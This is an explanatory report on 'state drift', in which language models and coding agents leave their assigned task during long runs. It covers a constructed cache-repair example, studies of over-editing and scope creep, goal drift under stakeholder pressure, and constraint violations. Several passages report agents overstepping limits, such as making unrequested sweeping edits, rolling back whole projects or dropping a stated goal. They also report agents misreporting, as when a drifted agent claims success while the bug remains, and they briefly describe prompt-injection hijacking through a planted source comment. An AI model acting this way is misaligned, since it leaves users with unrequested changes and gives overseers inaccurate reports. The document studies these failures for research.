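# State drift: how a model working through a long chain of steps leaves its original task for a different problem

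## What it means for a model to drift into a different problem

State drift, or drift, occurs when a language model switches from the task its user set to a different task, or to different premises, during one run and without anyone asking for the change. For example, a model told to solve a problem may end up explaining it instead, or one told to repair a program may end up making it faster. A run, which many papers call a trajectory, is everything the model produces on one task. A step is a sentence of reasoning, a turn of conversation or one use of a tool, depending on the study. The original task is what the user or the system prompt asked for, including the constraints stated there and any changes the user made later. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation.

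### How a model's output becomes its input

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₜ, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one:

P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

The surrounding software then chooses a token. The simplest procedure, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes, is to take the most probable token, but more often the software draws one at random according to the probabilities. It appends the token to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. This repeats until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a maximum length, as *A Survey on Large Language Model Acceleration based on KV Cache Management* (2024) describes.

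As a model writes, its output becomes part of its input. If a request takes up 50 tokens and the model has written 5,000, about 99 percent of the text used to produce the next token is the model's own. That share is a poor measure of influence, since the request may affect the next token far more than the rest of the text does. But the procedure has no step that compares the text so far with the request. The request affects the next token only as part of the sequence, so whatever keeps the model on its task has to work through that effect.

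Two developments have greatly increased the share of the text that the model writes itself. One is chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), this began as a way of wording prompts and later became part of training. In a method called STaR, a model generated many chains and was trained further on those that ended in the correct answer. Developers of current reasoning models do this on a much larger scale with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, and they reward a chain largely for its final answer. When only the answer is rewarded, a chain that strays from the question and returns gets the same reward as one that never strays.

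The other development is the agent, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines as a language model that uses tools on its own in a loop. The model acts, reads the result, and acts again. *ReAct* (2022) had models alternate between written reasoning and actions, such as calls to Wikipedia in the middle of answering a question, and today's agents follow the same pattern.

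Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software around the model combines the instructions and the user's request into a prompt. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Normally the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, so the user's request stays near the front while the text after it grows. Changing the tools or the model mid-conversation breaks this pattern, as does shortening a prompt that has grown too long. Each item in the prompt also has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority), so the user's words take priority over the model's own.

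The loop ends when the model stops calling tools and writes a message such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for". This message is the model's own account of its work, and a run that has left its task ends the same way as one that has completed it.

A model's context is the text it can read when it produces the next token, and its context window is the maximum length of that text. Bolin points out that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and so run out of window. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the long context with a summary from which the run continues. Codex does this automatically once the token count passes a threshold. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the model itself writes the summary, with instructions to keep design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details and to drop redundant tool output. It then continues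 from the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that compaction can discard details whose importance becomes clear only later. After a compaction, the model may be working from a paraphrase of its task, and any slant in the paraphrase carries over into every later step.

### A test, and a constructed example

A model has drifted if even a perfect version of its final output would not satisfy the original request. A perfect version is one that fully succeeds at whatever the output attempts. A wrong answer to the right question is an ordinary failure, because a perfect version of it would be the right answer. A clear and correct lecture on how to solve an equation shows drift if the user wanted the solution.

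The test is less useful when the request is vague, since a request like "improve the cache" rules out very little. It also applies only to the end of the run, so a model that drifted for fifty steps and then returned to its task still passes. For a run still under way, the question becomes whether perfectly completing what the model is doing now would serve the request.

In this made-up example, a shop's website keeps prices in a cache, a store of recent results that saves it from asking the database every time. The user writes, "Fix the race condition in the cache. Customers sometimes see the old price after an update." A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on which of two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) acts first.

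1. The agent opens the cache module and reads the functions that look up and store prices.
2. It finds that a lookup with no result fetches the price from the database, searches the cache for the right slot and stores the price there. It notes that another thread could update the price in between, and that the old price would then overwrite the new one.
3. It sees that the search goes through the entries one at a time, and notes that a slow search leaves more room for the collision.
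4. To find out how much room, it adds a benchmark, a small program that times lookups.
5. The benchmark shows that the search takes up nine tenths of each lookup. The agent records the search as the main bottleneck.
6. It replaces the list with a hash table, which finds an entry without going through the others. Lookups become six times as fast.
7. Most of the remaining time now goes into copying price records. The agent removes a needless copy, and the speed doubles again.
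8. It runs the project's tests, which use only one thread, and they pass. It reports that the cache handles twelve times as many lookups per second.

Each step is defensible given the one before. The diagnosis in step 2 is correct. The remark in step 3 is true and relevant to the bug, and a benchmark is a reasonable way to follow it up. Anyone with a benchmark and a bottleneck would do what the agent does in steps 6 and 7, and running the tests before reporting is good practice. But the race condition is still there. It will occur less often because the gap between fetching and storing is shorter, and this arguably leaves the user worse off because the bug is now harder to reproduce.

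By this test, the run clearly left its task, because customers would still sometimes see old prices even with a perfect hash table and perfect throughput. Readers will disagree about where it did so. One will point to step 3, where speed first comes in. Another will say that step 4 still served the repair and that the change came in step 5, when a measurement of the gap became a score to improve. A third will choose step 6, the first code change that does nothing to close the gap. If the context had been compacted after step 6, the summary "list replaced with hash table, copying is the next bottleneck" would have been accurate but would have left out the race. Information about the race would then have reached later steps only if someone or something had kept the note from step 2.

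### What is not drift

A false statement made while working on the right task is a different kind of error from drift. Suppose the agent puts a lock around the wrong variable and reports that the race is gone. The report is false, but the same work done correctly would be what the user wanted. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) and *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* both make this distinction between drift and hallucination, in which a model invents facts. The latter also distinguishes drift from the build-up of local errors.

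A false statement becomes drift when later steps build on it, because a premise of the problem has then changed. *When Thinking Drifts* (2025) examines models that answer questions about videos, and reports chains of thought that were logically sound but rested on visual details the model had made up. If the model mentions such a detail and then drops it, it has only made a false statement. Once the rest of the chain takes the detail as given, the model is reasoning about a different video from the one it was shown, and even flawless reasoning from there would miss the original question.

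Changing method on the same problem is not drift either, even when the change is a bad one. A solver of cryptic crosswords who gives up on an anagram and tries a hidden word is still solving the same clue. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for such switches in more than a million reasoning traces on crosswords, mathematics and sliding-block puzzles, using GPT-4o to judge whether a switch had occurred. They found switches in about 6.3 percent of traces, and these seldom improved accuracy. The models tested were small by current standards, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so the rate may not hold for larger ones. In a transcript, the problem is usually the same before and after a sudden "wait, let's reconsider", even though the phrase looks like a break in the run.

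Changes that the user asks for also fall outside the definition, because they become part of the original task. The distinction can be subtle, as in the experiments of Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) in *Technical Report*, where agents manage a simulated stock portfolio. In one setting, the system prompt gives the agent a lasting goal, such as low emissions, but tells it to pursue profit first as a means to that end, until the fund reaches a certain size. While the fund is growing, an agent that buys profitable, polluting stocks is following its instructions. Drift can begin only after the fund reaches that size, if the agent keeps buying such stocks or fails to follow its instructions to sell the ones it already holds.

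The last related failure is the hijack, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a comment in a source file that tells the agent to send out passwords. The model also ends up on another task, but it does so because the attacker asked it to, and the remedy is to stop it from following such instructions. Pressure falls between a hijack and drift. In another setting that Arike and colleagues designed, the portfolio agent receives emails from dissatisfied stakeholders and news of rivals succeeding with the opposite strategy, but no instruction to change its goal. An agent that gives way has drifted, since it switched without a planted command or an instruction from anyone with authority over the task. This is a less clear case of drift than the cache example, where nothing outside the run pressured the model to change.

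### The names in use

Researchers have not settled on a name, and the names they use differ in what they measure, sometimes by a good deal.

"Goal drift" is the most concrete term, because Arike and colleagues measure it from the agent's actions. They divide the stocks into those that fit the agent's goal and those that fit the competing goal, and compute the share of the available budget that the agent puts into the first group. The score is that share in an undisturbed baseline run minus the share in the test run. If the agent invests 80 percent of its budget in line with the goal in the baseline run and 60 percent under pressure, the score is 0.2. The score ignores what the agent writes about its intentions, so explanations that do not match the behaviour cannot distort it. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) applies the term and the stock-trading simulation to newer models, and finds that they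 hold their goal well under pressure but often inherit the drift when their context contains the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted.

"Problem drift" comes from work on multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model discuss a problem in turns. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, define it as a decay in performance as the debaters gradually diverge from the initial task. After each round r they score the group's current solution against the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1, and take the difference from the round before:

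FOCUSᵣ = M(ŷ⁽ʳ⁾, y) − M(ŷ⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾, y)

Here ŷ⁽ʳ⁾ is the solution after round r, y is the correct solution, and M is the score. A debate has problem drift if these differences sum to less than zero over a series of rounds, and it has recovered if the sum later returns to zero or above.

This measures the quality of the answer, which can fall for reasons that have little to do with leaving the problem. In the paper's example of problem drift, one debater introduces a logical error and the others accept it, which by the test above is a mistake within the right task. Eight human experts reviewed 170 debates with problem drift, and the faults they named most often were lack of progress (35 percent of cases), poor feedback (26 percent) and lack of clarity (25 percent). Of their eight categories, the closest to a changed problem is non-compliance with the task, which was less common. The measure can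 also miss drift, because a group that leaves the problem in the first round has no good solution to lose. The rates that Becker and colleagues report, from 6.6 percent of debates on one reasoning benchmark to 88.6 percent on a paraphrasing task, are therefore rates of decline in quality, and only some of that decline is drift to a different task.

Dongre and colleagues use "context drift" in two senses in the same paper. They introduce it as the gradual divergence of a model's outputs from behaviour consistent with the goal, and later describe it as the loss or corruption of relevant information in the context, which would be a cause of such divergence. Their measurement is closer to the first sense. At every turn, they calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities for the next tokens and those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, which is given the user's goal and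 the whole conversation. This divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and increases as they differ more. They rightly call it a proxy, because a smaller model may well phrase things differently from GPT-4.1 from the first turn while doing exactly what the user wants.

"Intent drift" is the term closest to the cache example. *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* uses it for runs in which each step looks correct but the whole gradually diverges from what the user intended. The paper scores each run by combining signals of meaning, structure and timing, and reports that these scores have a correlation above 0.82 with human ratings.

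The term "reasoning drift" applies to single chains of thought. *Think Right, Not More* (2025), a study of how models check numerical claims, uses it for cases where the model fixates on an aspect of the claim that is not central to whether the claim is true. *Answer Engineering* (2026) describes a broader problem, which it calls "prompt and stem drift". The stem is the part of an exam question that sets out the case. As the reasoning grows longer, the model drops constraints, loses details of the case or reinterprets variables until its argument no longer fits the question.

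Two other uses of "drift" can mislead a reader who searches for the word. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026), drift is the expected change from one step to the next in the probability that the model's current answer is correct. It is positive when further reasoning is likely to help, so a model can "drift" in this sense while working steadily on its task. This report uses "state drift" for the whole phenomenon, but *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it only when an agent acts on an outdated fact although the current one is in its context.

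*Stay Focused*, *Drift No More?* and *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* all define drift as a gradual departure from the task before they measure anything, but gradualness is a hypothesis about how models drift. A model that worked faithfully for two hundred steps and then switched to another task in a single step would also fail the test above, as the cache agent does, so the definition has to allow for any pace.

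Explanations of drift disagree about its cause as well as its pace. One is that each step departs slightly from the task, and because each builds on the text before it, the small departures add up to a large one. Another is that the model makes one decisive mistake, usually early, and competently carries it out for the rest of the run. A third is that the request stays in the context but has less and less influence on the next token as other text accumulates. A fourth is that the model may be drawn to a particular task favoured by its training or the material in front of it, such as optimising for a benchmark. A competing view is that capable models correct themselves along the way, so most departures stay small and a run like the one on the cache is an exception.

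## The forms drift takes: a changed task, a widened task, changed premises

The agent in the cache example swapped the user's task for another and never made the repair. Agents also widen tasks by doing more than the user asked. The test of a perfect final output catches only some of these cases. If an agent fixes a bug and tidies ten unrelated files, a perfect version of its work still contains the fix, so the run passes. The run fails if the user also asked to keep the change small, or if the extra work displaces the fix. A model can also keep the task but drop one of its premises, as when it plans a week of meetings and schedules someone on a day the user had ruled out.

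### Extra work in code

Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does. Human developers often mix some of it into a patch (a set of code changes) written for another purpose, and coding agents do the same. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Refactoring Runaway*, describe an extreme case from a public software project. The agent was asked to remove three lines of dead code (code that serves no purpose), but it produced 16,881 lines of structural changes across 89 files. The developers compared the effect to a buffer overflow, a serious kind of security flaw. In another case, the agent only had to raise a timeout so that an unreliable test would pass, but it added so much that the developers told it to "limit the changes to absolute minimum".

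To find out how common this is, Tian and colleagues studied the 128 Java issues in Multi-SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests. They read the issues to check that none was mainly a request for refactoring. Three agent frameworks, each running twelve models, had already made 4,608 attempts at these issues, and 3,691 of the resulting patches were usable. The researchers then used RefactoringMiner, a program that recognises more than a hundred kinds of refactoring, to search those patches and the ones human developers had written for the same issues.

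The agents refactored less than the developers. About 21 percent of the agents' patches contained at least one refactoring, compared with 37 percent of the developers', and the averages per patch were 0.66 and 1.75. Comparing patches issue by issue is more useful for studying drift. In 10.7 percent of cases, the agent refactored where the developer had solved the issue without refactoring. The reverse happened in 25.5 percent.

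The freedom a framework gives the model does not by itself explain why some frameworks produce more refactoring than others. Tian and colleagues suggest that more freedom leads to more refactoring, and SWE-agent, which gives the model a great deal, had the highest rate, at 26 percent of patches. But OpenHands, which is similarly open-ended, had the lowest, at 15 percent.

The rates also leave out two patches that may be the most complete departures from the task in the data. Both came from OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Pro and rolled an entire project back to an older version, changing 476 files in one case and 111 in the other. RefactoringMiner wrongly counted the rollbacks as 1,122 refactorings, and Tian and colleagues excluded them to avoid distorting the counts.

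To test whether the extra work stops the agent from resolving the issue, Tian and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for the difficulty of the issue, the size of the patch, the language model and the framework. Patches with refactoring had 58 percent lower odds of compiling into a program that can run, but their odds of passing all the tests were about the same as those of other patches (an odds ratio of 1.09, p = 0.54). Success varied more with the kind of refactoring. The odds were about a fifth as high for patches that changed the structure or parameters of a method, which is a function belonging to a class of objects, and more than four times as high for patches that removed something, such as an unused parameter.

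These are associations, and some of the harmful refactorings were attempts at the fix itself. One issue in the Jackson library required a new three-parameter method alongside an existing two-parameter one. Of the 34 usable patches, 22 resolved the issue, all by adding the new method. An agent running Qwen2.5-72B changed the existing method instead, which left the code without a required method, so it would not compile. RefactoringMiner records this as two refactorings, but the agent was still working on the right task and did it badly.

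For that reason, Tian and colleagues also had two models judge whether each refactoring was necessary to the fix. DeepSeek-V3.2 classed 46 percent as unnecessary, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 58 percent. No large group of human experts checked these judgments. The same models then rewrote the faulty patches, removing or repairing the refactorings they had objected to. The average share that compiled rose from 19 to 38 percent, but only 2.8 percent passed all the tests, which suggests that the refactoring was seldom the only problem.

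The models in that study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 18 newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra, and measured more directly whether edits were necessary. They divided each patch into blocks of changed lines, reverted one block at a time, and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, the block was unnecessary. They did this for 7,660 successful runs on the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified (500 Python repair tasks) and DeepSWE (113 longer tasks in five languages).

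On SWE-bench Verified, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer. Most of the extra edits were tests (61 percent) and documentation (13 percent), which a reviewer may welcome. On average, 11 percent of the blocks of actual code in a model's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14 percent in the developers' patches. On DeepSWE, about a fifth were unneeded for both agents and developers.

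The comparison with developers depends on the check used. A block of code can matter even if no test covers it, so Goel and colleagues added a second check that compares how the program behaves with and without the block. On SWE-bench Verified, the agents were 2.3 points better than the developers under the tests alone, but 4.5 points worse under the combined check. The second check probably favours the developers, however, because it uses the developer's patch as its reference.

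Goel and colleagues also probed the unneeded blocks and found that 89 percent changed what the program did, for example by suppressing an error on some nearby input. Only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded blocks came from steps in which the agent was exploring or debugging, while 83 percent came from the steps in which it wrote the fix. On DeepSWE, the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code (the rank correlation between success and the share of needed code was −0.59).

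Goel and colleagues analysed only runs that passed the tests, so their data cannot include a run that abandoned the repair. They measured how far agents widen a task they also complete, and found that agents and human developers widen tasks to a similar extent.

### A question that became a requirement

A run on SWE-bench Verified, described in Qiu and Gill's *Adversarial Review* (2026), shows where one piece of extra work came from. A main agent wrote code, a second agent reviewed it, and a third criticised the review, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The task, astropy-14182, was to let a Python library for astronomers accept a `header_rows` option when it writes a table in reStructuredText, a plain-text format.

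Without reviewers, the agent wrote a 24-line patch that passed the new option to the code that writes the table. The patch passed the hidden tests. With reviewers, the agent was still planning when the reviewer asked, "what if the user calls read() separately?" The critic did not object that this question went beyond the request. The main agent then added a new `read()` method and removed a setting that told the library on which line the data starts. This patch was 32 lines long and failed the tests.

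Nobody had reported a problem with reading tables, but once the question was in the plan, the main agent treated it as part of the specification, much as the cache agent treated its own timing measurements as a goal. Qiu and Gill call this scope creep. One could instead see the larger patch as a failed attempt at a fuller version of the same task, since someone who writes a table with extra header rows will probably want to read it back.

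The reviewers' questions helped on other tasks. On an issue in the plotting library Matplotlib, the unaided agent restored some settings after another function had wiped them. With a critic, the agent changed the function that wiped them, in about 20 lines instead of 45, and only that patch passed. Over all 500 tasks, the version with reviewers solved 75.2 percent, compared with 71.6 percent for the unaided agent, but used about four and a half times as many tokens.

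### Scoring drift by translating code back into tasks

Tests cannot measure drift well, since an agent may fail them while working on the right task or pass them with thousands of unrequested lines. A method developed at Meta compares the code with the request directly. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, use language models in three stages:

1. A model infers what the developer wanted from the conversation with the agent, its plans and any linked task descriptions. It does not see the code.
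2. Another model reads only the code change and lists the tasks that the change carries out. This is the back-translation.
3. A third prompt compares the list with the inferred wishes, which Maddila and colleagues call intents, and gives a drift score from 0 to 100.

Keeping the agent's own summary out of the second stage matters because a drifted agent may still report success. In the cache example, the list would be roughly "replace the list with a hash table, remove a redundant copy, add a benchmark". The intent was to stop customers from seeing old prices, and nothing on the list does that, so the change would fall into the rubric's worst category.

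| Category | Score | What the change does | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect alignment | 0–10 | Meets every intent and adds nothing harmful | 0.889 |
| Minor drift | 11–25 | Meets every intent with trivial deviations | 0.667 |
| Moderate drift | 26–50 | Meets most intents, some only in part, or adds noticeable harmful extras | 0.341 |
| Significant drift | 51–75 | Meets only some intents, or adds extras that carry real risk | 0.409 |
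| Major drift | 76–100 | Meets no intent, or adds severe extras such as deleting a feature | 0.812 |

The rubric covers both unfinished and widened tasks. Extras count against a change only if they are risky or clearly out of scope, so an agent is not penalized for adding a missing safety check unasked.

The last column gives F1 scores for how well the model's categories matched those of human annotators on 118 code changes. F1 combines the share of the changes the model put in a category that belonged there with the share of the changes belonging there that the model found, and a perfect score is 1. The model recognised good alignment and major drift well but did poorly on the moderate and significant categories. Overall, it chose the same category as the annotators 64 percent of the time, and its scores were off by an average of 10 points on the 100-point scale.

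Maddila and colleagues also stress a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.907. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and the quadratic version penalises large disagreements far more than small ones. The high value means that most errors landed in a neighbouring category. The sample also helped raise it, since nearly half of the 118 changes belonged to the two extreme categories, which are the easiest to recognise. The researchers deliberately balanced the sample to test every category, so it does not indicate how often agents drift in ordinary use.

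Users would most want a reliable score in the middle range, where this one is weak, because few people need help to see that an agent has done nothing they asked. If the first stage misreads the request, the comparison also measures distance from the wrong target. On a separate set of 121 changes, the intents inferred in that stage matched those written by a researcher with an F1 of 0.860, as judged by a language model.

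*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) shows how much the measured rate of constraint violations can depend on the choice of judge. Seven models wrote research proposals from briefs with five to eight hard constraints, such as a budget, and two models scored the same proposals for adherence on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-5.4 scored the proposals 0.535 points lower on average than Claude Opus 4.6 did. When users pressed for improvements, 7.9 percent of GPT-5.4's proposals stretched or broke a constraint according to Opus, and 42.1 percent according to GPT-5.4 itself. Human raters found violations in 30 of 109 proposals from the experiment. A score of 2 or lower from the model judges identified only 5 of them.

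The two judges did agree that adherence fell under pressure, and by roughly how much. A model's scores may therefore be good enough to compare two conditions even when they measure the absolute rate poorly. Maddila and colleagues used their model's scores for such a comparison and found that developers who saw the drift score for a code change reduced it by 5.76 points more in the next version than developers who did not. But the developers had chosen whether to use the interface that displayed the score, and the same method scored both versions.

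### Changed premises

When a user adds conditions over several turns, a model can record all of them correctly and still give an answer that breaks one. Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, calls this satisfiable drift. "Satisfiable" means that some answer could still meet all the recorded conditions. In a contradiction, the recorded conditions have become inconsistent, so no answer could meet them all.

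Suppose that Ada, Ben and Cleo are each to give a talk, one a day from Monday to Wednesday, and that the user adds one constraint per turn:

- c₁: Ada cannot speak on Monday.
- c₂: Ben must speak before Cleo.
- c₃: Cleo cannot speak on Wednesday.

After the first two turns, the model proposes Ben, Ada, Cleo, which is a valid order. When c₃ arrives, it swaps Ben and Cleo and proposes Cleo, Ada, Ben. This satisfies the first and third constraints but breaks the second, because Ben no longer speaks before Cleo. The three constraints are consistent, since the order Ben, Cleo, Ada satisfies them all, so a program that only checks the record for consistency would find nothing wrong.

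Suppose the model misreads the last message and records "Cleo must speak on Monday". The record then contains a contradiction, because Ben would have to speak before Monday and no timetable allows that. Checking the record is enough to expose this error.

If L is the set of recorded constraints, A is the answer, Φ(A) is the answer written as constraints, and SAT means that some assignment satisfies everything in a set, the two failures are:

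Contradiction: SAT(L) is false.

Satisfiable drift: SAT(L) is true, but SAT(L ∪ Φ(A)) is false.

Kawada built a benchmark around this distinction, with 816 test problems in scheduling, seating and logic grids. Each problem runs for four to ten turns and adds one to three constraints per turn. Four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, attempted every problem: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. After every turn, a language model extracted the new constraints into the record, which Kawada calls the ledger, and the Z3 solver checked the ledger and the answer.

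Of the four ways Kawada compared of running the models, the best was MUS-Repair, which gives a model up to two more attempts when a check fails. If the ledger is contradictory, the feedback includes a minimal set of conflicting constraints. If the ledger is consistent but the answer breaks it, the feedback reports a conflict. MUS-Repair raised accuracy on every model, from 54 to 69 percent of turns on gpt-oss-20b but only from 28 to 30 percent on Qwen3-8B. Nearly all the remaining errors were satisfiable drift: all 3,970 on Qwen3-8B, 3,438 of 3,504 on Qwen3-32B, and all but three of 3,892 on the two gpt-oss models together.

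Kawada could separate the two failures only in the runs with MUS-Repair, so their proportions without repair are unknown. In those runs, contradictions in the ledger were rare at every check, including those before a retry. They occurred 212 times on Qwen3-32B and at most four times on each of the other models, while answers conflicted with a consistent ledger thousands of times on every model.

This result is less surprising given the benchmark's design. Kawada generated the problems so that the user's constraints never conflict, which means the ledger can contain a contradiction only through a mistake in recording them. Contradictions would presumably be more common with users who change their minds or ask for impossible things.

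Kawada concludes that models "forget" earlier commitments, and some transcripts fit that description. In one seating problem, Qwen3-8B correctly put Karen in seat 3 on the first turn, then moved her to seat 4 on the fourth, after the user had added three constraints about other people. But on the second turn, it had seated Charlie next to Frank immediately after the user asked it to keep them apart. Both errors count as satisfiable drift, although the constraint on Charlie and Frank was too new to have been forgotten. A model may break a constraint because it has dropped it, or because it tried to meet all the constraints and failed, which is an ordinary mistake by the test in the previous section.

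The fall in accuracy over a conversation has the same two possible explanations. With MUS-Repair, gpt-oss-120b fell from 93 percent correct on the first turn to 40 percent on the tenth, and Qwen3-8B fell from 72 to 6 percent. If a model met each turn's constraints with its first-turn accuracy, independently of the other turns, expected accuracy after ten turns would be 0.93¹⁰, or 48 percent, for gpt-oss-120b and 0.72¹⁰, or 4 percent, for Qwen3-8B. These values are close to the measured ones, so the growing number of constraints could account for most of the decline even if the models lost none of the early ones.

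*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing models with a single constraint. It simulated long conversations using constraints drawn from real conversations. Even with one constraint, accuracy fell as the conversation grew, in some cases by more than 11 percent. With several at once, it fell by more than 40 percent. Conversation length and the number of constraints therefore both seem to reduce accuracy, and the number of constraints appears to matter more.

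To check whether a model that breaks a constraint has lost track of it, one can ask the model to restate it. In Kruthof's experiment, a user pressed for changes over six turns, with requests such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component". After each of the first five turns, the model had to restate the brief in a separate copy of the conversation, so its answer never entered the main one. In every run where a length limit did not cut off the final restatement, the model reproduced the constraints with at least 80 percent accuracy. Yet by Opus's scores, four of the seven models stretched or broke at least one constraint in more than half of their final proposals, and by GPT-5.4's scores, six did.

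The restatements show that the model could find and repeat a constraint at about the time its proposal departed from it, so "forgetting" is a poor description of these cases. They do not test memory, though, because the brief was still in the context. Opus scored 91 percent of the faulty proposals as stretching a constraint without clearly violating it. The pressure explains part of the effect, since a request for a more novel proposal gives the model a reason to stretch a budget limit that still applies. When the user wrote only "Continue" for the same number of turns, adherence was about a third of a point higher on the four-point scale.

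A premise can also change at the start of a run, for example when a model answers the familiar version of a puzzle that the user has altered.

### From solving to explaining

Explaining how to solve a problem instead of solving it appears to be the least measured form of drift. None of the studies above counts it separately. In Maddila and colleagues' rubric, it would be a failure to follow instructions, the same category as ignored constraints and missing pieces of work. Becker and colleagues' experts often found a lack of progress in debates with problem drift, but debaters who make no progress may still be trying to solve the problem.

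A coding agent that described a repair without making it would normally leave an empty patch, and 441 of the 4,608 attempts that Tian and colleagues collected (9.6 percent) ended that way. An agent that crashed or ran out of time could also leave an empty patch, so 9.6 percent is at best a rough upper limit on how often those agents described a repair instead of making it. In Kawada's benchmark, an explanation in place of a timetable would count as an unparseable answer, along with answers that were cut short or badly formatted. To separate these cases, someone would have to read the failed outputs and record whether each one attempted a solution.

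## The view that small deviations accumulate

If drift is a build-up of small deviations, there is no single point where the agent in the cache example left its task, which is why readers disagree about where it happened. A reviewer who compared each step only with the one before would have found no problem, even though the agent started with a race condition and ended with a throughput figure.

Models build each step on their own earlier output, which supports this view. If step 4 slightly favours speed, step 5 starts from text that already favours it. If step 5 then shifts further towards speed, the two shifts add up, and later steps inherit both even if they add no shift of their own.

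Small deviations add up to a large one only if they tend to go in the same direction and the model does too little to correct them. Suppose each of 100 steps shifts the work by one unit. If every shift goes in the same direction, the work ends up 100 units from where it started. If the directions are random, many of the shifts cancel out, and the typical distance is the square root of 100, or 10 units. If the model also moves the work back toward the request a little after each step, the distance can stay small however long the run is.

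### How errors grow with length

During basic training, a language model predicts each token of a human-written text from the human-written tokens before it, so a bad prediction doesn't carry over into the next one. In use, the model continues its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. One mistake may leave the model with a text unlike those it was trained on, and so make another mistake more likely.

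Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, analysed text generation as a form of imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert. They report that exposure bias makes errors accumulate, which lowers the quality of the text. They find that perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, does not capture this effect. Perplexity is normally calculated on human-written text, so the model never has to continue its own mistakes.

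Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how fast such errors can grow. Suppose a learner copies an expert through a task of T steps. While it is in situations like those in the expert's examples, it makes a mistake with probability ε at each step. Each step off the expert's path adds 1 to its loss.

In the worst case, the learner cannot find its way back, because the expert never made the mistake and so never showed how to recover from it. A mistake at the first step then costs T, a mistake at the second costs T − 1, and a mistake at the last costs 1. The probability that the first mistake falls on any given step is at most ε, so the expected cost is at most

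ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

This grows with the square of T, and the usual statement of the result is the simpler, looser limit εT². A learner that returns to the path right after each mistake has a loss of only 1 per mistake, or about εT in total.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the upper limit εT² is 10 lost steps and the sum above is about 5, while the learner that recovers loses εT, or 0.1. Doubling the task's length quadruples εT² to 40 but only doubles εT to 0.2.

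At an error rate of 0.001, about 90 percent of the 100-step runs behind these averages contain no mistake. In the other 10 percent, the first mistake comes about halfway through on average, and every later step fails too. The quadratic growth therefore comes from single mistakes that the learner never repairs, not from small departures that add up. The same result could also support the view that one decisive mistake causes drift.

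In slides for a 2023 debate at New York University, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that if a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets n steps in a row right with probability pⁿ. At 99 percent accuracy per step, a run of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) state the assumptions behind this calculation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Every step must have the same accuracy, independent of the other steps, and the model must never correct itself, so any error ruins the run. The result changes a great deal without these assumptions. If the model repaired nine out of ten errors, the effective error rate would fall from 1 to 0.1 percent, and 90 percent of the runs would succeed. Language models do recover from damaged text to some extent, according to He and colleagues. If the errors were not independent and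 all fell in one run out of ten, the other nine would succeed, even with the same average accuracy of 99 percent per step.

The same formula also gives grounds for optimism. The number of steps a model can complete with a success rate of s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 99 percent accurate on each step has a one-half chance of completing a 69-step task, and at 99.9 percent accuracy it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. Sinha and colleagues conclude that gains that look negligible on short tests can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

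### Models that continue their own mistakes

To test whether accuracy per step stays constant, Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which the model keeps a running total. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the user names one or more words, and the model adds their numbers to the total. In the paper's example, "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, so the first total is 57. The next two words, "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), bring it to −39. Because the model is given both the plan and the knowledge it needs, the task mainly tests execution, meaning how reliably the model carries out a plan it is given.

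Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model changed the total by the right amount, even if the total was already wrong. A mistake at turn 10 therefore does not count again at turn 11, and a model with a constant error rate would score the same at every turn.

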